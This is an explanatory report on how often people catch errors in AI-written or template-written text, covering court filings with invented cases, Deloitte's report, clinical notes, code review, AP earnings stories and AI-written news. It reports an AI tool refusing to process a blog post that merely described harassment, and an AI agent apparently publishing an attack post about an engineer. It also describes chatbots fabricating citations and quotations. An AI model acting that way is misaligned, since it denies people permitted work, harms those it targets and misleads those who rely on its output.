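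Both studies of graders used models that made more obvious mistakes than those of 2026, so the results don't establish how often today's graders notice errors. The studies do show that people paid to evaluate a text don't always notice what is wrong with it.

### The detection rates compared

Some errors in these experiments were much harder to catch than others, so the rates below don't show which profession is best at catching them. Only two of the experiments compared machine-written text with human-written text, and neither measured how many known errors people caught. The others show that reviewers miss many errors in machine-written text, but not that they miss more because a machine wrote it.

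| Task | Type of error | Comparison group | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors approving AI-drafted replies (Medical Economics) | Four planted medical errors | None | 35% or less for each error |
| Editors revising abstracts (Hazra and colleagues) | None planted | Editors of human-written abstracts | Not measured |
| Translators correcting Italian and Dutch (Sarti and colleagues) | 13 planted critical errors | Translators who saw highlights | 44% without highlights, 60–63% with them |
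| Translation group correcting French (Minder and colleagues) | The machine's own errors, many of them minor | Subject experts | 54% corrected, against 72% for the experts |
| Translators editing unlabelled text (*What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*) | Errors already in the text | The same translators editing human translations | Not measured |
| Crowdworkers grading model answers (Hosking and colleagues) | The models' own factual errors | The researchers' own check | At most about 9% in confident answers and 57% in cautious ones |
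| Programmers reviewing AI-written code (McAleese and colleagues) | Planted bugs | AI critics | Substantially lower than the AI critics' rate |

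## Records from courts, consultancies, clinics and software teams

Records of ordinary work in courts, hospitals and companies seldom show what share of errors people catch because, unlike in experiments with planted errors, the total is usually unknown. But the records do show how people review machine-written text when a real client or patient depends on it, and sometimes who notices the mistakes.

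### Invented cases in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and language models sometimes invent such decisions. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. The filing cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

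Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of similar cases. It normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. Most entries involve fake citations.

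*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database has grown from 206 cases in July 2025 to 2,334 in November 2026. Most of them involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). These people often can't get a lawyer, and many may not know that a chatbot can invent a case or where to look one up. Ignorance of the tool is a more natural explanation for their errors than careless review.

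Without knowing how many filings people prepared with AI, nobody can tell whether 2,334 is a lot. Charlotin told NPR in 2025 that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found (MPR News, 2025). By November 2026 he thought there weren't that many, "all things considered".

The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions. Meanwhile, legal use of AI seems to be growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. So the rate of invented citations per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, which would mean the rate fell because fewer errors reach reviewers, rather than because reviewers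 catch a larger share.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a 2026 Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which professional review failed twice. The plaintiffs' lawyer used a generative AI tool to revise a brief and filed it without verifying the citations. Under American court rules, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. In January the defendants told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to using AI and filed a corrected version, but it only removed the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

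Trust in the tool might explain the first brief, but haste or neglect seems a more likely explanation for the second, because by then the lawyer knew the text was unreliable. The same is true of an Alabama lawyer who promised not to repeat the mistake and then, according to Scientific American, cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". The state's supreme court sanctioned him in April 2026.

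Penalties vary widely. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over fictitious citations in three filings and ordered the lawyer to pay the other side's costs, up to $10,000. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that another judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. That judge wrote that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse" but still granted part of the lawyer's motion.

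### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, such as pausing their payments. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that did not exist and quoted a passage that was not in the Federal Court judgment it named, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). Deloitte later admitted using AI.

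Christopher Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors. Accounting Times reports that he noticed more than a dozen fabrications attributed to his own colleagues. He could therefore recognise a fake title in his field without checking the whole reference list. A journalist at the *Australian Financial Review* took his concerns to the government. Emails released by DEWR, the employment department that commissioned the report, show a senior official asking Deloitte for an explanation by the end of the day.

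The department quietly replaced the report in October 2025. The new version dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes but still contained errors, and the department published further corrections in February 2026. Deloitte repaid A$97,587, or about 22% of the contract, according to The Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release from a political party that had questioned officials about the affair.

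In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Someone therefore broke a review rule, and neglect is the best-supported explanation. It is unclear from the letter whether staff skipped the review because they trusted the text or because they were short of time. One bad report also can't show how often Deloitte's reviews fail, because the number of its other reports that used AI is unknown.

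### Messages and notes in clinics

Hospitals keep better counts of how often their staff use AI text. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 physicians at a large academic hospital answered 919 messages over 16 weeks and could start each reply from an AI draft or a blank page. They used the draft in 58% of replies, and in 43% of those they kept a large part of its text, so about a quarter of all replies relied heavily on the AI's wording. Those replies took 153 seconds on average, against 157 for replies from a blank page, so the physicians don't seem to have been approving drafts with little checking to save time. This suggests more care than in the simulation where most doctors missed each planted error, but the hospital's figures don't show how many errors the physicians missed.

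AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, are now common too. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used one to draft 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. Of the 960 notes with editing data, the physicians left 14.9% unchanged, and the median note had 9% of its words changed.

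The physicians may have checked many of the unchanged notes and found that they needed no changes. They also rated 356 drafts for errors and had no concerns about 68% of them. But 18% of the rated drafts left out something the physician would have included, and 11.5% contained invented information. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as an instruction the doctor never gave to take aspirin for ankle pain. The physicians could recognise these errors because they had been in the room, but they could not report any they overlooked.

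One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the AI's words, while another changed 69.3%. Personal taste and medical specialty probably account for part of this gap. But *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 real consultations and found that edits to facts, such as test orders, symptoms and prescriptions, were much more common than edits to style. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians whose notes faced more scrutiny from billing departments and lawyers reported putting more effort into corrections. Some used the AI only for the parts of a note where they considered it reliable. This looks more like selective trust than a belief that the drafts are free of errors.

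Audits of drafts give very different error rates depending on how strictly the auditors count. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI reviewers, with doctors checking a sample of their findings, confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products described physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. When the researchers varied the reviewing standard on a subset of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Two hospitals comparing their doctors' detection rates would first need to agree on what counts as an error.

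Researchers would have to audit notes after doctors sign them to find out what the doctors miss, and very few studies do this. The most encouraging figure comes from older speech-recognition software for dictation. *For the record*, a review of the field, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced this way from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word often looks odd on the page, so reviewers may catch it more easily than something a language model has made up.

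A small test of AI-drafted discharge notes for emergency patients, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, did look at the finished versions. Auditors found one made-up detail in 50 drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The auditors also found six omissions, but when the physicians wrote notes for the same cases by hand, they left out the same details 58% of the time. So when a signed AI note lacks a detail, the doctor might have left it out without the AI too.

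### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit changes to a shared codebase as pull requests, which a colleague reads and approves before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. The average active developer's output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them.

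The company's total volume grew even faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

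The number of pull requests without human review grew more than these percentages suggest, because the total also grew. Of every 1,000 earlier pull requests, about 110 had no human review. At the later rates, the same length of time would produce 3,100 pull requests, and about 990 would have no human review.

The details point mostly to a lack of time rather than automation bias. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. The company also began letting AI tools approve some changes automatically, so in those cases managers had decided that nobody needed to look. An approval without comment could mean that the reviewer read the code and found nothing wrong, or that they barely opened it.

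The study also compares pull requests labelled as AI-written with others by the same developer in the same month, a comparison that most workplace records lack. After adjustment for size, the AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to approval. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers relax when they see that a machine wrote the code, although developers may have used AI for different kinds of work.

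Despite the thinner review, the proportion of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Better AI may have made fewer errors, the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the old human reviews may not have been catching many serious bugs. But reversals are a crude measure of quality because they miss bugs that nobody has noticed or that a developer repairs in a later change. He and colleagues therefore rule out only a sudden collapse in quality.

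### Do people question polished work less?

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its model Claude from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or an interactive tool. The users in these conversations gave more detailed instructions than other users but scrutinised the result less. They were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

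This fits the worry that people assume work is finished when it looks finished, but Anthropic offers two other explanations. Factual accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page, and people may check the work after they leave the chat, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

Anthropic's follow-up, *How people check Claude's work*, gives some support to the second of these. An AI interviewer questioned 129 people who had signed up for the company's courses, and 51% described checking Claude's output against something outside the conversation, such as a source document or another person. Most were experienced users who had volunteered to talk about checking, so the figure is probably too high for the general public. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that people use its product carefully.

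The interviewees' main difficulty was a lack of expertise, though Anthropic had expected it to be time pressure. One person watched videos to learn enough about gardening to judge Claude's advice.

### Who found the errors

In *Mata*, *Leiske* and the Deloitte affair, outsiders challenged the text after the people responsible for it had let it through. A lawyer gains from discrediting an opponent's brief, and Rudge had good reason to care about fake research in his field. These outsiders also knew enough to recognise the errors. But if a lawyer deletes an invented case before filing, it never appears in Charlotin's database, so we can't tell from these records how often the people responsible for a text catch its errors.

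In the clinics, the doctors responsible for the notes found many of the errors themselves. They knew what the patient had said, and Taylor and colleagues had asked them to look for mistakes. But no opposing lawyer checks a signed note, and Sorin and Klang (2026) warn in *AI Scribe Safety* that other doctors may copy a wrong dose into later records. The software study measured reversals but did not record who had spotted the problem.

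Lawyers and consultants usually have the expertise to check a citation, so Anthropic's finding about expertise doesn't explain their failures well. Incentives may explain more. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites research on service workers in which the main reason for not checking AI-generated content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. Courts do pay attention to errors, but much of the burden still falls on people other than the lawyer responsible. A New York judge pointed out in a January 2026 ruling that an invented case wastes the time and money of both the court and the opposing party.

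## Corrections of news written from templates

News organisations were correcting machine-written stories years before they had language models. The best-documented case is the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency that has automated its stories about company earnings since July 2014. Because these stories come from templates, readers can often tell from a correction what went wrong.

### The Associated Press system

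The Associated Press (AP) uses software from Automated Insights to turn listed companies' quarterly profit figures into stories within seconds. The figures come from a database maintained by Zacks Investment Research, a financial data company, and AP journalists helped to write the templates. When AP announced the system in June 2014, it said that staff would check every story at first and that it hoped to move to spot checks later.

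Five reporters tested the system by comparing its stories with the companies' press releases, according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*. They looked for everything from spelling mistakes to faulty calculations. In July 2014 Lou Ferrara, an AP managing editor, told Poynter that people had checked all the stories so far (Poynter's *AP's robot-written stories have arrived*). That October, the stories began going straight to the AP's customers. Most went out without an editor's review, How We Get To Next's *Taming the Wild West of Journobots* later reported.

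AP staff had written about 300 earnings stories a quarter. By January 2015 the software was producing more than 3,000, according to Tow Center's *Limitations*, and by 2018 it was producing about 3,700. It was still in use in July 2026, when the Associated Press (2026) published an automated story on Netflix's latest results.

### Claims of fewer errors

AP managers have consistently said that the automated stories contain fewer errors. Only Ferrara gave figures, telling the researcher Andreas Graefe that the error rate had fallen from about 7% to about 1%, mainly because the software did not mistype or transpose digits (Tow Center's *Potentials*). In Roush (2015), *AP boosts its automated earnings story output*, the assistant business editor Philana Patterson spoke of "far fewer errors". Lisa Gibbs, who led the AP's work on automation, made a similar claim in 2018 in Depp's *AI Promising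 More, Better Reporting From AP*.

None of them explained how the AP counted errors. Ferrara's percentages could cover every error that staff found, or only those that led to a published correction. Corrections alone would miss any mistake that nobody reported, and the software covers many small companies, and stories about them attract few readers. The claim is still plausible.

Even if the percentages are right, the number of faulty stories may have risen. About 21 of 300 stories would be faulty at the old rate, compared with about 30 of 3,000 at the new rate.

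Ferrara and Patterson both blamed the remaining errors on wrong numbers in the source data. Patterson said in January 2015 that this was "pretty much the only time" an error would now occur. Six months later, the AP published a story containing an error with a different cause.

### The Netflix story

On 15 July 2015, Netflix shares began trading after a seven-for-one split. Each share had become seven, each worth a seventh as much, so shareholders had neither gained nor lost. Netflix reported its quarterly results the same day.

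In an automated story on Netflix's earnings, the AP reported a profit of 6 cents a share, far below the 32 cents analysts expected, and announced in the headline that the company had missed forecasts (Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*). The AP also reported in the story that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the beginning of the year, according to Business Insider's *Humans*.

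The table shows the same four figures in old and new shares. The July price comes from another AP story that day, and the January price is an estimate based on the reported 71% fall.

| Figure | Per old share | Per new share |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 42 cents | 6 cents |
| Analysts' forecast | 32 cents | 4.6 cents |
| Price at the start of the year | about $338 | about $48 |
| Price on 15 July | about $687 | $98.13 |

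The software combined the two columns. It compared the profit per new share with the forecast per old share, and the July price of a new share with the January price of an old one:

98.13 / 338 = 0.29, which looks like a fall of 71%

The correct comparison multiplies the July price by seven:

(7 × 98.13) / 338 = 2.03, a rise of about 103%

Netflix had therefore beaten the forecast, and its share price had roughly doubled. Fortune (2015) also found that Netflix had beaten the forecast, though it used a lower one, equivalent to 28 cents per old share.

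Each of the four figures could be correct on its own, so the mistake was harder to find with the AP's method of testing. A press release would confirm the profit of 6 cents but would not normally give the analysts' forecast or the share price in January. But someone who followed the company would have known at once that its shares had not lost most of their value.

Splinter and Business Insider both credited a Twitter user, @nycsouthpaw, who apparently noticed the error. Ferrara told Splinter that day that the AP did not yet know the cause, and that if the software had used the wrong numbers, it would be "no different than when a human makes an error". The AP corrected the story, and most of the sites that had copied it changed their versions.

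Michael Liedtke, an AP reporter, also made a mistake about the split that day. His article correctly said that the shares had more than doubled, but it placed the split in the previous week, and the AP issued a correction (Liedtke, *Correction*). His mistake would have been much less likely to mislead an investor.

Netflix split its shares again in November 2025, this time ten for one (Netflix (2025)). The next automated earnings story, Associated Press' *Netflix* (2026), gave a forecast of 55 cents a share, which would have been about $5.50 without an adjustment for the split. The 2026 stories also leave out the change in the share price, which the AP had included in *Netflix beats 2Q profit forecasts* a year after the error. Leaving it out removes one chance of getting it wrong, though the AP may have had other reasons.

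### Other corrections and their causes

The AP's automated stories carry a notice naming Automated Insights and Zacks, and its corrections usually name them too. Eleven such corrections from 2015 to 2021 show several kinds of error. The AP seldom gives the cause, so sorting the errors involves some guesswork.

Three of the stories seem to have gone wrong because the software had no rule for a change in the company:

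- Three weeks after the Netflix error, the Associated Press corrected a story in which shares in Graham Holdings had supposedly fallen. After adjustment for businesses the company had spun off, they had risen by about 33% that year.
- In August 2018 the Associated Press corrected a reported 75% fall in the shares of Keurig Dr Pepper, which had begun trading only in July after a merger. The story had also presented one of the merging companies' results as those of the new company.
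- In November 2020 the Associated Press corrected a reported 48% fall in the shares of Match Group. Match had separated from its parent company in July, and its shares had since risen by 21%.

*Automated Content Production* describes an automatic check at the AP that alerts an editor to wild anomalies, such as a 90% fall in a share price. If 90% is the actual threshold, the check would have missed all these cases as well as the Netflix error. It would even miss a seven-for-one split in a share whose value had not changed, since the apparent fall would be 1 − 1/7, or 86%. A lower threshold would catch more errors but also send editors more stories about shares that really had collapsed.

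Five other stories contained wrong results. The Associated Press (2018) gave AeroVironment's quarterly revenue as $47.1 million when it was $73 million. The AP made smaller errors in Hanover Insurance's annual revenue, which its 2018 correction raised from $5.16 billion to $5.18 billion, and in Prudential's loss per share, which the Associated Press (2020) changed from 68 to 70 cents. It also reported a loss for Radian, which had made a profit of $135.1 million (Associated Press, *Correction*, 2020), and made a similar mistake about Spire's results for the previous year (Associated Press, 2020). These errors most likely came from the data feed, but we can't tell from a correction whether a person typed a number wrongly or a program misread it.

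Two errors could have come from either the data feed or the template. In 2016 the Associated Press (AP) reported that Illinois Tool Works had missed expectations when it had beaten them (Associated Press' *Correction*). In 2018 the AP made the same mistake about the energy company FirstEnergy, which had earned 28 cents a share, or 62 cents adjusted for one-time items. The adjusted profit beat the forecast. The software may have compared the forecast with the unadjusted profit, either because a rule selected the wrong figure or because the adjusted figure had not arrived in the feed.

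In the last correction, the Associated Press (2021) fixed the name of the bank that Kearny Financial owns, which was part of a description that people have to keep up to date. Graefe found that most corrections of the AP's automated stories involved similar minor errors, such as the wrong headquarters or quarter end date.

At least three of the eleven corrections therefore contradict the claim that wrong source data caused all the remaining errors. The eleven are not a random sample, so they can't show which cause was most common.

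### Did anyone approve Quakebot's stories?

Quakebot, the *Los Angeles Times* earthquake program, relies solely on alerts from the US Geological Survey (USGS). Slate (2014) reported that each draft waited in the newspaper's publishing system for an editor to approve it. An earthquake woke the program's creator, Ken Schwencke, at 6:25 one morning in March 2014. He glanced over the draft and published it within about three minutes. He had felt the earthquake, so he had good reason to believe the alert.

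An editor in Los Angeles had no such evidence in May 2015, when signals from Alaska and Japan led to three false alerts for places farther north. According to USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, a seismologist quickly deleted the false readings, but a software fault kept the deletion notices from reaching subscribers. However, Ben Welsh, who led the newspaper's data team, remembered a correction arriving after ten minutes. The newspaper updated its post and published a second article about "ghost" earthquakes.

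An editor could have checked these alerts in seconds against the number of tweets per minute that mention an earthquake, which the USGS also publishes. According to Graefe, that number was 56 for the real earthquake off Japan and zero for the false alerts.

The claim that an editor "trusted the algorithm" also comes from Graefe's account. But he does not name the editor or quote anyone from the newspaper about the decision, so he may have inferred the editor's trust from the rule that a person had to approve each story. This makes the case weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears.

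The same uncertainty affects a more embarrassing error in June 2017. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology had corrected the location of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake that struck Santa Barbara in 1925 (Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017)). The USGS email system misread the year as 2025 and sent an alert, and the *Los Angeles Times* reported the earthquake as news. The newspaper retracted the story 20 minutes later, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017), though the article's log records an update about the error six minutes after the alert.

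A spokesperson told iMediaEthics (2017) that an editor reviews every Quakebot post before publication. But the newspaper described its tweet about the earthquake as "automated", and Gizmodo (2017) called the article "automatically published". *Automated Content Production* also says Quakebot publishes short stories by itself. These sources don't establish whether anyone approved this article.

If an editor did approve it, they probably barely looked at it, because they missed several warning signs. The alert had a date eight years in the future, which is why few other news organisations acted on it, according to the BBC report *California earthquake alarm sounded*. The USGS emails carry a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them. The newspaper later pointed out that people in Los Angeles would have felt such a large earthquake before the email arrived.

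The USGS responded by requiring a person to confirm such alerts, but newspapers can still publish its other false alarms. In March 2026 *The Sacramento Bee* published stories about several nonexistent earthquakes based on USGS alerts and left them online after the agency had withdrawn the data, as SFist (2026) reported. Another of the newspaper's bots reported a wildfire in Ventura County, California, apparently after confusing the county with Valencia County, New Mexico. The state fire agency alerted the newspaper, which corrected the story, but the local news site Hoodline had already repeated it and had to publish its own retraction (Hoodline's *Correction* (2026)).

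### Editing thousands of stories at once

Automation moved much of the editor's work from individual stories to the data and templates behind them. In *Automated Content Production*, Gibbs says that an editor on the AP's breaking news desk now has to keep track of changes such as share splits and new headquarters. She estimated that this took about two hours a month, or six hours a quarter. Spread over 3,700 stories, that is about six seconds each. Reading each story for one minute would take about 62 hours.

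Maintaining the data is therefore very efficient, but it relies on somebody knowing about a change before the software uses the old information.

Templates can be hard to edit too. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, generated 52,000 texts for its project The Opportunity Gap. "Editing one narrative does not mean you've edited them all," said ProPublica's Scott Klein. Editors there found that a change that improved one text could be wrong in another.

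One solution is to check a sample. RADAR, the British local news project, checks about one story in ten against the data. If it chooses them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty story is roughly

1 − 0.9^m

where m is the number of faulty stories. If a template produces 250 local versions and 20 are wrong, the chance is about 88%. If only one is wrong, it is 10%. Sampling is therefore good at finding a fault that affects many places, but poor at finding an unusual case like Netflix. An editor who opens a faulty story may also fail to spot the mistake.

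The Norwegian News Agency tested 70 or 80 versions of its football software before using it, and decided not to publish an automated report when something exceptional had happened in a match. This avoids errors about events that the templates can't handle, as long as somebody recognises that the match was exceptional.

### Trust in an editor or trust in the design

The Netflix error most likely reached readers because nobody had planned a review. The AP had started sending automated stories straight to customers nine months earlier. According to Poynter (2014), it had promised that major companies would still get plenty of human attention, but this may have meant separate articles like Liedtke's. If no editor read the automated story, the managers were the ones who trusted the system, since they had decided that a person no longer needed to check each story.

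That decision was partly reasonable. They had tested the system for months, and if Ferrara was right, only about one story in 100 contained an error. Suppose again that a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors. At an error rate of 1%, checking every story is worthwhile only if the average error does more than $250 of damage (2 / (0.8 × 0.01)). Getting a bank's name wrong probably does less, but a false report that a share has lost 71% of its value could do far more. Investors seem to act on these stories, since *Automated Content Production* cites a study in which automated coverage raised trading in a company's shares by about 11%. The AP therefore had strong reason to check stories that reported large price changes, even if it did not check most others.

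The later errors about Keurig Dr Pepper and Match Group, in 2018 and 2020, are harder to excuse because they repeated a known type of mistake. By then the AP knew that a change in a company could make share-price comparisons wrong. Its managers may have trusted their improvements too much, or they may have accepted occasional errors in order to cover so many companies.

If an editor approved Quakebot's false alerts, automation bias is a likely reason the editor missed the errors, although the rush to publish first is another. If the software published the 2017 story by itself, somebody had bypassed the review that the newspaper said it required.

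*The Sacramento Bee* seems to have relied on the design, as the AP did. Its notice once said that software had generated the article from journalists' templates. After the false reports, SFist found a new version saying that journalists had "created, reviewed and edited" the templates. A reader could easily take this to mean a journalist had checked the story.

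## Corrections of news written with language models

Anyone who knew about Netflix's share split could work out how the AP's software had made its error. Readers can seldom do this from corrections of model-written news, because a language model has no single rule that someone can find and fix. But the corrections often show who was supposed to check the text and who noticed the mistake, and in a few cases the person responsible has explained how it got through.

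### Errors that got past an editor

The technology site CNET told readers that an editor had "thoroughly edited and fact-checked" its AI-drafted finance explainers, according to The Washington Post's *A news site used AI to write articles* (2023). But "What Is Compound Interest?" said that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300, bringing the balance to $10,300. An editor who redid the multiplication would have got the same number and still had to notice that it was the balance rather than the earnings. Gizmodo's *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles* lists five significant errors in this article, including a wrong figure for the cost of a car loan.

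People outside CNET discovered the problem. In January 2023 a marketing executive, Gael Breton, drew attention to the stories' AI label, which readers could see only by clicking on the byline. Futurism, another technology site, then alerted CNET to some of the errors, and CNET corrected the compound-interest article on 17 January. Its finance team later audited all 77 stories.

In a note on the results, CNET reported that a small number of stories had needed substantial correction and others had minor faults, such as incomplete company names and transposed numbers. A handful contained sentences that were too close to someone else's, either because the editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or because the checker had failed. In one correction, quoted in CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*, CNET said it had replaced phrases that were "not entirely original".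 CNET gave no total, but Roush (2023), in *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI stories*, cites The Verge's count of 41 corrected stories.

Those 41 stories are 53% of the 77, so the editors let at least one fault through in at least 53% of the faulty drafts. If only 60 drafts had faults, the figure would be 68%. Many of the faults were small, though, and the editors may have added some themselves.

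The audit suggests that the editors could have caught more faults the first time, because the same team that had approved the stories found dozens once it went looking. The editors seem to have lacked suspicion or effort more than ability, although during the audit they also knew what Futurism had found and probably had more time.

Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Post that he wondered whether the "seemingly authoritative AI voice" had led the editors to lower their guard. Gizmodo suggested a different reason. Editors can usually assume that a human writer has tried to get the facts right, but they have to question every phrase from a machine because it has no intentions, and CNET was publishing up to 12 of these stories a day. Both explanations are plausible guesses by outsiders, as CNET did not explain in its note why its editors had missed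 so much.

The errors in Bloomberg's AI-written summaries should have been easier to catch, because the correct information was in the articles they summarized. The company began adding the summaries to its stories as bullet points in January 2025. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen of them, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). One article correctly reported that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but its summary was wrong about when a broader set of tariffs would take effect. Another summary wrongly claimed that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans, according to The Washington Times (2025). Bloomberg removed faulty summaries and added notices to the articles.

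The company defended the project by saying that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards. The 36 or so that it corrected would make up the other 1% if it had produced about 3,600 summaries. If it had produced many more, some substandard summaries either never reached readers or stayed online uncorrected.

Bloomberg also said that journalists had "full control over whether a summary appears", both before and after publication. But a journalist can have that control without reading the summary, so it is unclear whether reviewers missed these errors or nobody read the summaries. The *Daily Beast*, an American news site, later used AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories. It also had safeguards, but an error still got through, according to *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026).

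In April 2026, *The Sacramento Bee* published an AI-written version of its story about Eric Swalwell, who has since resigned from Congress. The reporters who checked it missed a sentence that mixed up his accusers, even though they had worked on the original story. Four of the witnesses were anonymous, which probably made their accounts easier to confuse.

An editor changed the article shortly after publication without adding a correction, which CJR considers an apparent breach of McClatchy's policy. Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, replied that the company's journalists had reviewed the article and "confirmed it was factual". He cited the review as evidence that there was no error to correct, which is a poor argument if the reviewers missed one.

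Workload is a more natural explanation for this error than a widespread belief in AI among the Bee's staff. More than 30 of its 40 journalists were protesting against the company's use of the technology that month, though the reporters who reviewed the Swalwell article may not have been among them. Ariane Lange, the union's vice chair, told CapRadio that the tool "doesn't know fact from fiction". She also said that managers had "strong-armed" reporters into editing AI versions of their stories. Several McClatchy journalists complained that they had to check the tool's output on top of their existing duties, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*.

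Some of McClatchy's managers trusted the tool more. Kathy Vetter, the company's chief of staff for local news, told a staff meeting in March that using it to reformat stories was "faster and more accurate than doing it manually", TheWrap reports. A manager who believes this has little reason to give reporters more time for checking, so even sceptical reviewers could miss errors.

### Quotations that nobody compared with the source

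A reporter who uses AI to gather material is often the only person who knows that the material needs checking, because the editor sees only a quotation in a colleague's draft.

On 13 February 2026, Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer whom an AI agent had apparently attacked in a blog post. Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, wanted exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog. According to his statement in Tobitt, he tried an experimental AI tool, which would not process Shambaugh's post because it described harassment, and then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. At some point, paraphrases ended up in his notes as quotations.

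Shambaugh recognised that the quotations were not his words. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* he guessed that ChatGPT or a similar program had been unable to open his blog, which blocks AI agents, and had made up plausible quotations instead. Edwards, however, said he had pasted in the text himself. If Edwards is right, quotations can be wrong even when the program is given the source, so someone still has to check them against it.

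Ars Technica withdrew the article. Two days after publishing it, the site admitted in an *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had generated the quotations, and called their publication "a serious failure of our standards". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Kyle Orland, the other author, said he had always followed the site's AI rule to the best of his knowledge. Even a co-author may not know how a quotation got into a draft. Futurism confirmed that the site dismissed Edwards later that month.

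Edwards reported on AI for a living, so he almost certainly knew that language models invent things. He did not say that he had trusted the tool.

Peter Vandermeersch wrote a newsletter about journalism on Substack, a platform where writers publish directly, so he reviewed his own work. He used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google Gemini to summarise reports and then worked from the summaries. In March 2026 *NRC*, a Dutch newspaper he had once edited, reported that its contributor Menno van den Bos had found quotations he could not verify in 15 of 53 posts.

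Eight of the people Vandermeersch misquoted were commentators whose words he claimed to have taken from a single CJR project, according to *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), a CJR essay by one of the eight. Vandermeersch published an apology, and the media company Mediahuis suspended him from his fellowship.

His explanation that he had trusted the summaries is the clearest description of automation bias in any of these cases. But trust in AI cannot explain everything he did. He also admitted noticing late in 2025 that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotations, and he did not correct them at the time. Not everyone accepts his claim that he should have presented the quotations as paraphrases. The CJR essayist searched for anything they could have paraphrased and found nothing.

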